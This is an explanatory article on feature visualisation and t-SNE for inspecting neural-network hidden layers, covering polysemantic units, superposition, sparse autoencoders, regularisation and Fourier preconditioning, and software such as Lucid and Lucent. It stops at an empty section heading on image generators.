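# Feature visualisation and t-SNE for inspecting the hidden layers of neural networks

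## Hidden layers and two ways of picturing them

Feature visualisation and t-SNE are two methods for inspecting the hidden layers of neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's answers are good enough. The network works in stages, called layers. The first layer takes in the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their outputs are long lists of numbers that nobody chose or labelled.

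Feature visualisation produces an artificial input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) takes a whole layer's responses to many inputs and plots each input as a point in two dimensions, placing inputs with similar responses near one another.

### What a layer computes

A hidden layer consists of units. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function such as the ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Suppose the previous layer puts out 2 and 1 for a photograph of a cat, and unit A has the weights 1.5 and 2 and the constant −1. The sum is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. If the previous layer puts out 0 and 0 for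 a photograph of a teapot, the sum is −1, which the ReLU replaces with an activation of 0.

Add two more units and two more photographs, with invented numbers, and the layer's behaviour fits in a small table.

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| fox | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| car | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| teapot | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is a vector containing the layer's complete response to one photograph. It is also a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. For real layers, this space has hundreds or thousands of axes.

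In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. One filter at one position is a neuron, and all the neurons that share a filter form a channel. "Unit" here means a neuron or, in an image network, a channel. Usage in the literature is looser. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extends "channel" to the vision transformer, which handles an image as a sequence of patches. In that paper, a channel is one coordinate of the hidden state, pooled over all the patches.

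A direction is a weighted combination of units. In the table, unit A minus unit C gives 4 for the cat, 3 for the fox, 0 for the car and −3 for the teapot, so this direction is positive only for the two animals. No single unit is on for both animals and nothing else, because A is also on for the car, B is on for the teapot but not for the cat, and C is on only for the car and the teapot. A unit is itself a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is also a direction, found by a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a few components at a time.

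Each column of the table shows which inputs a unit responds to. For unit A, these are the cat, the fox and the car. Nobody can fill in a column for every possible image, so activation maximisation, the search behind feature visualisation, looks directly for an input that would give the unit its highest activation. Comparing rows shows which inputs the layer represents similarly. The cat is about 2.2 from the fox in activation space and about 5.4 from the teapot. The points for three units can be plotted directly, but a layer with hundreds of units needs a mapping method that arranges the points on the page so that near neighbours stay near.

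Both tools are static in the sense that they leave the trained network unchanged. Activation maximisation changes the input step by step while keeping the weights fixed; Nguyen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does the reverse. t-SNE keeps even the activations fixed and moves only the points on the plot. An interactive picture, with sliders and pop-up examples, can still be static in this sense. An intervention, by contrast, changes the network's computation, for example by setting unit A to zero to see whether the network still recognises cars. A static picture can show what activates a unit or which inputs a layer places close together, but it does not show what the later layers do with either.

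*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation in June 2009. The method holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the input of fixed norm ρ that most excites a unit, $x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta, x)$. Hubel and Wiesel had set a precedent in neuroscience in the 1950s, when they showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain angles. Erhan and colleagues tested their method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. For most units, nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern. This consistency broke down on 20-by-20 patches, and they doubted that higher-layer units would still produce simple pictures on larger images. A year earlier, van der Maaten and Hinton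 (2008) had introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* as a method for high-dimensional data of any kind. Their examples were raw images of digits, faces and objects, not hidden-layer activations. They called the scatterplot a map and used class labels only to colour the dots. To map a hidden layer, researchers give t-SNE rows of activations instead of rows of pixel values.

### Why a single neuron may be the wrong thing to picture

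Picturing one unit at a time assumes that each unit stands for one thing. The standard counterexample is unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed that this unit responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later rejected the explanation that it detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars. The images that excite it contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, or the shiny front of a car, with no feature common to all of them.

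A unit like this is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. This makes its pictures and connections harder to use. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

Researchers already disagreed about how far to trust units in general. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that most strongly activated individual units in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They then repeated the search along random directions in the same layer. Both searches gave rows of images that looked related, and they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole, with no special role for the units. But they judged the rows by eye,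 without a score. Rows of digits can also look related fairly easily, because there are only ten kinds and a row made up almost entirely of twos will look coherent whatever direction produced it.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted the concepts that a layer's units detect instead of judging the units by eye. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and measured their overlap with each marked concept, dividing the area common to both by the total area the two cover. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector. They then randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's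 fifth convolutional layer, which turns each of its 256 axes into a mixture of the original units. The score fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations lowered it gradually. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and the network would give the same answers. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found a large drop in AlexNets trained on two other image collections.

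The count misses any concept that the labelled images lack, and because it keeps only the best-matching label for each unit, it could record a neuron like unit 55 as a detector of one thing. The 80 percent drop is therefore good evidence that units are better places to look than random directions, but weak evidence that each unit has a single meaning. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that, in their experience, random directions often look interpretable, though less often than units do. That is compatible both with rows that look sensible to the eye and with a fifth of the detectors remaining after a rotation.

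The dispute affects feature visualisation but not t-SNE, because t-SNE starts from the distances between activation vectors and a rotation preserves those distances. The rotation that removed four fifths of the detectors would therefore not change t-SNE's input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes the special status of the units' own axes to functions like the ReLU, which act on each unit separately and so encourage features to line up with units. The paper calls such a layer's axes a privileged basis. Some parts of a network lack one. The paper's example is the residual stream of a transformer (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to). One could scramble its coordinates, unscramble them in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. There is much less reason to picture a single coordinate of this stream, so "channels"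 in a transformer should be treated with caution when they are coordinates of it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with individual units, but some units, such as unit 55, still respond to several features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage and colleagues say they have no definition they are fully happy with. When a layer has more features than units, some units must help represent several features.

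*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to understand completely. The network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

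The pentagon's overlapping directions work as long as features are rarely active together. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading for that feature is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the readings for the other two are about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a constant of −0.31 removes the small positive ones but reduces the true reading to 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19 before the constant is added, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so the network's output would be wrong. Spaces of many dimensions have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension.

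Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from this. Superposition is also not the only cause of polysemantic units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and others in which polysemanticity arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations. Still, polysemanticity is widespread in language models. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, and only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 percent, captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activations.

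If features are overlapping directions, we have to find those directions before we can picture them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool. An SAE takes a layer's activation vector x, computes a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of z. One common form is $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and a larger λ forces more zeros. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is called a latent. For the cat in the table, a good SAE might have only an "animal" latent active, whereas unit A alone could not tell the cat from the car.

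In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on early layers of the network that contains unit 55. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and revealed curve detectors that were missing from a family of neurons other researchers had studied closely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds that many SAE features are substantially closer to a single meaning than individual neurons are.

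SAEs do not recover everything a layer holds. In a network for neutrino physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares single latents with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labels and may use all 256 dimensions of the layer. The latents gave readable measures of some physical properties but may not have isolated all the information available, though a probe trained on labels should do better. A deeper doubt about directions is that one direction may have different effects at different strengths. In a purely linear network, doubling the activations would double everything downstream, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that in a real network the change can switch later neurons on or off. Latents also tend to be most interpretable at their highest activations, according to *Evaluating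 SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). Activation maximisation works at that extreme, or beyond it, so the image it finds for a latent may be a poor guide to the latent's role at the modest strengths it has on most inputs.

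## Making an image that strongly activates a unit

### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation needs a target, a single number f(x) that the network computes from an image x. The simplest target is the activation of one unit. With the weights frozen, the search is for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

Nobody can find this image exactly for a real network, because f has many separate peaks and there are far too many possible images to try. Researchers climb instead. They start from random noise and compute the gradient of f, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the target would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. The calculation is backpropagation, the same backward pass through the layers that training uses to adjust weights, continued as far as the pixels. Each step moves every pixel in proportion to its gradient:

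$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here ε is the step size, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting by trial. The search can stop once the activation passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the two inputs to Unit A from the earlier table are pixels, both with the value 1. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5, and the gradient is the unit's weights, (1.5, 2). With a step size of 0.1, one step moves the pixels to 1.15 and 1.2 and raises the activation to 3.125. Every further step adds another 0.625, so the search needs some limit on the pixels. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the input. Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation, passes the pixel values through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The search can also fail to start. If both pixels start at 0, the sum is −1 and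 the ReLU outputs 0. Small changes to the pixels leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero.

### Choosing the target

The target does not have to be a single unit. In the table below, a(i, j, c) is the activation of channel c at position (i, j) of a convolutional layer.

| Target | Number to maximise | What the picture tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | a(i, j, c) | one pattern in one place |
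| Channel | sum of a(i, j, c) over all positions | the same pattern repeated across the image |
| Direction | weighted sum of several channels | a blend of those channels' patterns |
| Whole layer | sum of a(i, j, c)² over positions and channels | whatever the layer already responds to, exaggerated |
| Class score | the class's output before the softmax | evidence for the class |
| Class probability | the class's output after the softmax | evidence for the class, or against the others |

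In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel target for most of their images. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to successive layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier. The early layers gave edges and fine textures, the middle layers gave honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the late layers gave fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the repeated tiling in the middle and late layers may help the network recognise objects at any position or size. A simpler explanation is that the channel target adds up the response at every position, so an image with twenty copies of a pattern scores higher than an image with one, whatever the network uses the pattern for. The neuron target counts only one position, so it doesn't reward this repetition. Lucent uses the neuron at the centre unless the user names another.

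An image can also be optimised to activate a direction, which is a weighted sum of activations, in the same way as a channel. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image for the sum of a channel that responded to black-and-white images and one that responded to mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. The same method can be applied to SAE latents, since each has a direction that can supply the weights.

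DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for making hallucinatory versions of photographs, uses the whole-layer target. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units that are already most active have the most influence on how the image changes. The search therefore amplifies whatever features the layer detected in the starting image. The resulting pictures are striking but reveal little about any particular unit.

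To make an image for a class in the last layer of a classifier, one can maximise either the class's score or its probability. The network first computes a score for each class, often called a logit, and the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose there are three classes, with a score of 2 for the target and 0 for each of the others, so that the target's probability is 0.79. Raising the target's score to 5 lifts its probability to 0.99, but so does keeping it at 2 and lowering the other two scores to −3. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding anything that looks like the target. This is the usual argument for maximising the score, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that doing so gave better-looking images.

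They mention a rival explanation, which is that climbing through the softmax is just harder. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues give for its gradient supports this. Write $s_i$ for the probability of class i and $a_i$ for its score:

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x} = s_i \left( \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

At a random start in a network with a thousand classes, $s_i$ is around 0.001, and this factor makes every step about a thousand times smaller. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes $s_i$ and leaves the term in brackets. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, whereas Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried a similar reformulation and saw no improvement. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nguyen and colleagues also used a learned model of natural images, and Olah, Mordvintsev and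 Schubert agree that a strong model of that kind makes probabilities usable.

Maximising the score for "hartebeest" tends to produce an image that also activates the "impala" unit, sometimes more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The bracket helps with this problem too, because subtracting the other classes' gradients pushes the search toward features that only the hartebeest has. To see how a network tells two similar classes apart, another option is to maximise one score minus the other.

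### Why the plain search produces noise

The search as described so far raises the activation but produces a useless image. Nguyen and colleagues ran it for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person would see only fine speckle. This speckle is high-frequency noise. Any image is a sum of waves, from low-frequency ones that change gradually across the whole picture to high-frequency ones that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that carefully tuning the step size did not remove the noise. Long searches revealed some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominated.

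Part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Some use strided convolution, in which the filter moves two or more positions at a time. Others use pooling, which replaces each small block of values with a single value, often the largest. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two windows and the others under one. If every filter weight is 1 and the three outputs count equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. These stripes come entirely from the overlap of the windows, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. Max pooling is cruder, since it passes the gradient to the largest value in each block and gives the others zero. *Note on Feature Visualization* points out that the backward pass through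 a convolution is a transposed convolution, the same operation that image generators use to enlarge their pictures, and treats the two kinds of method as closely related.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think striding and pooling explain an important part of the noise, and say they do not fully understand the rest. The network's sensitivity to tiny changes probably contributes too. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the gradient is typically 0.01 per number, moving each number by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the target by about 15, yet nobody would see the difference. Applied to a photograph, a change like this produces an adversarial example, an image that a network misclassifies because of a perturbation people can barely see. In a well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich. The plain search for a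 maximising image is nearly the same procedure, but starts from noise instead of a photograph.

Some of this noise is meaningful, however. Zhu and Cangelosi cite work showing that networks can classify well using fine patterns that people cannot recognise. If a unit relies on such patterns, removing them makes the picture easier to read but less faithful to the unit, and every method of reducing the noise does this to some degree.

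### Remedies, from none to real photographs

The general approach is to subtract a regulariser R(x), which is large for unnatural images, and to climb f(x) − R(x) instead of f(x). Nguyen and colleagues give this a probabilistic reading. If p(x) is the probability of meeting image x in the world, each step is the sum of three movements:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y_c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

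The first movement makes the chosen unit $y_c$ more active relative to the rest of its layer, the second makes the image more natural, and the third is random noise that adds variety. The plain search sets the last two to zero, which amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely. The simplest regulariser comes from assuming that each pixel follows a bell-shaped distribution around grey. Every step then fades the image slightly by multiplying it by 1 − λ. This limits extreme colours but does little to reduce flicker.

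Total variation penalises high frequencies by measuring the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Feature visualisation* (2018), a blogger's tutorial that rebuilds these methods in code, uses the sum of squared differences. For a row of five pixels, the sum is 0.25 if the values rise evenly from 0 to 1, 1 if they jump from 0 to 1 once, and 4 if they alternate between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest for the alternating row, as intended, but it is also four times as large for a clean edge as for a smooth ramp, so the optimised images lose legitimate edges along with the noise.

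Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. In Lucent, the operation replaces the image with a mixture of (1 − k) parts of itself and k parts of a blurred copy. With k = 0.1, a broad wave that the blur reduces by 1 percent loses 0.1 percent of its strength per step, while pixel-level variation that the blur removes entirely loses 10 percent. Blurring therefore acts as a penalty that grows with frequency, and it weakens edges too. A bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar, preserves some of them. Nguyen and colleagues note that a filter can do things a penalty cannot, because the search applies the filter directly to the image and does not need its gradient.

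**Random transformations.** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so the image has to activate the unit in all these versions. In the row of seven pixels, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2 in the middle. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps the two values, so the stripes average out over many random shifts. Rotation and rescaling also disturb fine patterns, because the program must interpolate between pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that even small transformations are very effective, especially alongside a frequency penalty. However, the resulting image can't show responses that depend on exact position or on detail finer than the shifts, so a unit tuned to a precise alignment with the pixel grid would look less specific than it is.

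Neither of these families does much to control the overall layout of the image. An image made for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but the search changes pixels one by one and can raise the activation more easily by adding more skin. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Researchers have tried starting from the average of real training images and favouring changes near the centre, which makes the images modestly more coherent but adds settings to tune.

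**Learned priors** restrict the search more strongly, using a second model trained on real images. Most often this model is an image generator, and the search runs over its inputs instead of over pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results. But if the generator could already draw good peppers, a well-formed pepper is weak evidence that the classifier has learned what a whole pepper looks like.

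**Dataset examples.** Instead of optimising an image, one can search a dataset of real images for those that activate the unit most. These images are natural, and the search can also include images that activate the unit moderately. But real images contain many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and more such photographs will not show which. The dataset may also lack the images that would reveal what the unit detects. Optimisation is useful because a branch that contributes nothing to the activation has no gradient, so it does not appear in the optimised image.

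A strongly regularised image can include features that merely co-occur with what the unit detects, while a weakly regularised one can be dominated by patterns that never occur in the network's normal inputs. For an important unit, it is worth making both images and looking at dataset examples as well.

### Penalties and preconditioners

Some early programs blurred the gradient instead of the image, which multiplies the gradient's frequency components by fixed factors. Unlike a frequency penalty, this changes the route the optimisation takes without changing which image is best. Mathematicians call it preconditioning.

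A toy image with only two waves makes the difference exact. Let $x_1$ be the strength of a low-frequency wave and $x_2$ the strength of a high-frequency one. The target responds to them with weights w = (1, 3), three times as strongly to the fine wave, and a term that grows with the size of the image keeps the search bounded:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}|x|^2 = x_1 + 3x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

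The gradient is (1 − $x_1$, 3 − $x_2$), which is zero at (1, 3), so that is the best image. Now penalise the second wave nine times as much, replacing $x_2^2$ with $9x_2^2$. The gradient becomes (1 − $x_1$, 3 − 9$x_2$), and the best image moves to (1, 1/3). For the preconditioner, keep the original target and multiply the second entry of its gradient by 1/9. The first step from (0, 0) is now in proportion (1, 1/3), exactly the direction of the penalised optimum. But the scaled gradient is still zero only at (1, 3). With a step size of 0.1, the three searches go like this:

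| Steps | Plain | Penalty | Preconditioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.03) |
| 10 | (0.65, 1.95) | (0.65, 0.33) | (0.65, 0.32) |
| 100 | (1.00, 3.00) | (1.00, 0.33) | (1.00, 2.02) |
| 500 | (1.00, 3.00) | (1.00, 0.33) | (1.00, 2.99) |

After ten steps, the penalty and the preconditioner give almost identical images. After five hundred, the preconditioned search has restored nearly all of the high frequencies. So the number of steps matters much more with a preconditioner than with a penalty.

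Changing the variable has the same effect. If we set $x_2 = z_2/3$ and do gradient ascent on $z_2$, the gradient is a third as large, and each change in $z_2$ changes $x_2$ by a third as much, so $x_2$ moves a ninth as far per step. Feature visualisation programs usually use this method. They store the image in a different set of coordinates, convert it to pixels before passing it to the network, and use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to those coordinates.

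Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert chose coordinates in which the features of natural images are uncorrelated and equally strong. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, but an image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the waves that make it up, are not, as long as pixels relate to their neighbours in the same way all over the image. Low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones in natural images, so the program multiplies each coefficient by a factor that falls with frequency. Lucent divides by the frequency by default, so a wave with one cycle across the image gets a factor a hundred times larger than a wave with a hundred cycles.

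The improvement comes from the scaling rather than from the Fourier transform itself. Apart from a constant factor, the transform is a rotation of the space of images, so plain gradient ascent takes the same path with or without it. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing high-frequency noise, but the algorithm they print has no scaling step. As printed, it would follow the same path as a search over pixels, and any improvement would have to come from the random transformations it also includes. This argument does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each coordinate separately, so their path depends on the choice of coordinates. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) goes further than scaling with a method called MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave at its natural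 value and searches only over where the waves' peaks fall.

Colours also need to be decorrelated, because a pixel that is bright in red is usually bright in green and blue too, and the Fourier transform does not remove this correlation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured the correlations between colours in the training images and used them to define uncorrelated colour coordinates. Using these coordinates multiplies a plain gradient step by the matrix of correlations. For two colours with a correlation of 0.9, a gradient that would raise red and lower green, (1, −1), becomes (0.1, −0.1), while a gradient that would raise both, (1, 1), becomes (1.9, 1.9). Strong colour contrasts can still form, but in this example they form nineteen times more slowly than changes in brightness.

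Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether preconditioning acts as a regulariser or only reaches the same image faster. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not converged. But with all other regularisers off, the preconditioner still reduced high-frequency patterns. This is weak evidence of regularisation, because in the toy example an unfinished preconditioned search has weak high frequencies even when its final image does not. However, a real network has many peaks rather than the toy target's single one, and the direction of the early steps can decide which peak the search climbs.

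### The 2017 recipe

The full procedure in *Feature Visualization* combines the preconditioner with random transformations. The image starts as random coefficients in the colour-decorrelated Fourier space. The optimiser is Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, and it runs for 2,560 steps. At each step the program converts the coefficients to pixels and applies the following transformations, in this order, before passing the image to the network:

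1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, which avoids artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees drawn at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The network computes the target for the transformed image. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the transformations and the Fourier transform to the coefficients, and Adam updates them. The search uses the transformations, but the final picture is the untransformed image.

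The recipe has no explicit frequency penalty. Instead, scaling, random transformations and stopping the search at 2,560 steps limit the high frequencies. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps, and Lucent's default is 512. The toy example suggests that different step counts can produce images with different amounts of fine detail from the same unit, so two visualisations are comparable only if both their targets and their step counts match.

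### Software

Olah, Schubert and others released their code as *Lucid*, a library for TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks. Its maintainers describe it as research code that volunteers look after. It does not support TensorFlow 2, the version in use since 2019. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, the owners have archived the repository and last changed it on 6 February 2023.

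Most people who want the 2017 recipe use Lucent, Lim Swee Kiat's adaptation of Lucid for PyTorch. Lucent's documentation credits Tom Lieberum with later development. The defaults include the Fourier image, the decorrelated colours and, according to the code reproduced in *Note on Feature Visualization*, Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. A user who sets the step count to 2,560 therefore gets close to the original procedure. The transformations are also worth checking, because Lucent lets users replace the standard set.

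It is less clear whether anyone maintains Lucent. Its documentation describes the project as under active development, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the repository on 21 March 2025. But the latest packaged release listed by piwheels' *torch-lucent* is version 0.1.8, from 1 May 2021, so the ordinary installation command installs code that is several years old. The developer of a fork on GitHub writes that the original seems abandoned and no longer runs in Google's Colab notebooks with current versions of PyTorch and kornia, an image-processing library. Someone starting today would do better to install from the repository than from the package.

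Other libraries implement parts of the recipe. Horama, a compact PyTorch library, includes a version of the Fourier method, but PyPI's *Horama* page says that only MACO is an official reproduction. An earlier description in serre-lab's *Horama* sent people who wanted the 2017 method to Lucent. Xplique's *Feature Visualization* page also recommends frequency-space preconditioning and removing the softmax before maximising a class. In Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)* tutorial, the Fourier option is off by default, and the printed output includes a warning that PyTorch will remove the Fourier function the code calls.

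The procedure needs only one Fourier transform, one table of colour correlations, six transformations and a standard optimiser. For a researcher with a recent version of PyTorch, writing it from scratch may be less work than repairing an old library, and it lets the researcher see every setting that affects the image.

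## Getting varied images, and images from larger networks

The 2017 recipe produces one image per run, and one image can mislead even when the search has worked properly. For example, the optimised image for unit 143 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a in *Feature Visualization* contains a pair of eyes and edges that curve downwards, so the unit looks like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together and pushed them to differ, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they shared a fur texture. Real photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm that it responds to this texture, and one of them shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

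The first image activated the unit, but a single image can't show which of its parts matter. Erhan and colleagues found that nine random starts usually led to roughly the same pattern, so repeating the search from different noise rarely gives varied images, and another method is needed.

### Starting from clusters of real images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, got variety by changing the starting image. The class "bell pepper" covers red and green peppers, whole and cut, alone and in piles. They suspected that a search with no instruction about which kind to draw ends up drawing fragments of several. They call each kind a facet. For a class output of CaffeNet, their procedure is:

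1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images differ most.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE and divide the map into ten groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm.
4. Average the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre of each group.
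5. Run activation maximisation from each average image instead of from noise.

The bell pepper unit gave images of a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, groups of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The grocery store unit gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. For some of the grocery store images, CaffeNet's top label was "custard apple" or "fig", and "grocery store" came second. This matches the training set, where many grocery store photographs show only rows of produce. For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated the unit most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers, but the facets diverged from the third layer on, and one unit gave both a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches far away.

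The number of facets is a setting, so if it is set to ten, a unit with two real facets would still get ten images. Each result also keeps colours and layout from its starting image wherever they don't affect the unit's activation. If one image shows a red pepper and another a green one, the unit can respond strongly to peppers of either colour, but colour may not affect its response at all. Comparing each result with its starting image would show what the search changed.

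### The diversity term

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used no real images to get variety. They optimised several images at once and added a term to the target that is larger when the images differ. A comparison of raw pixels would reward trivial changes, such as shifting the picture slightly, so they borrowed a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting one image in the style of another. It uses the Gram matrix of a layer's channels:

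$$G_{cd} = \sum_{i,j} a(i,j,c)\, a(i,j,d)$$

Each entry is large when channels c and d are active at the same positions, wherever those positions are. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images p and q, with vec(G) standing for the matrix written out as one long list:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p} \sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\text{vec}(G^{(p)}) \cdot \text{vec}(G^{(q)})}{\|\text{vec}(G^{(p)})\| \, \|\text{vec}(G^{(q)})\|}$$

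The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. Image P has fur at both positions and an eye on the left, all at strength 1, so its matrix, read out as a list, is (2, 1, 1, 1). Image Q has the eye on the right instead, but its list is the same, so moving the eye does not raise the diversity term. Image R has no eye, and its list is (2, 0, 0, 0). The cosine between P and R is 4/(2√7), or about 0.76, so replacing Q with R raises the diversity term from −2 to about −1.51.

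The diversity term removed the eyes from some images for unit 143. It can also add eyes, because adding one to an image without any raises the term by the same amount, whether or not the unit responds to eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that unrelated features, including eyes, can appear for this reason. The images can also differ in unnatural ways. The varied images for unit 9 of layer mixed5a showed that it responds to many kinds of ball, but they did not separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls as a set of real images would. Checking the unit's activation for each image is useful, since an image that differs from the others but activates the unit weakly shows more about the diversity term than about the unit.

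### Image generators

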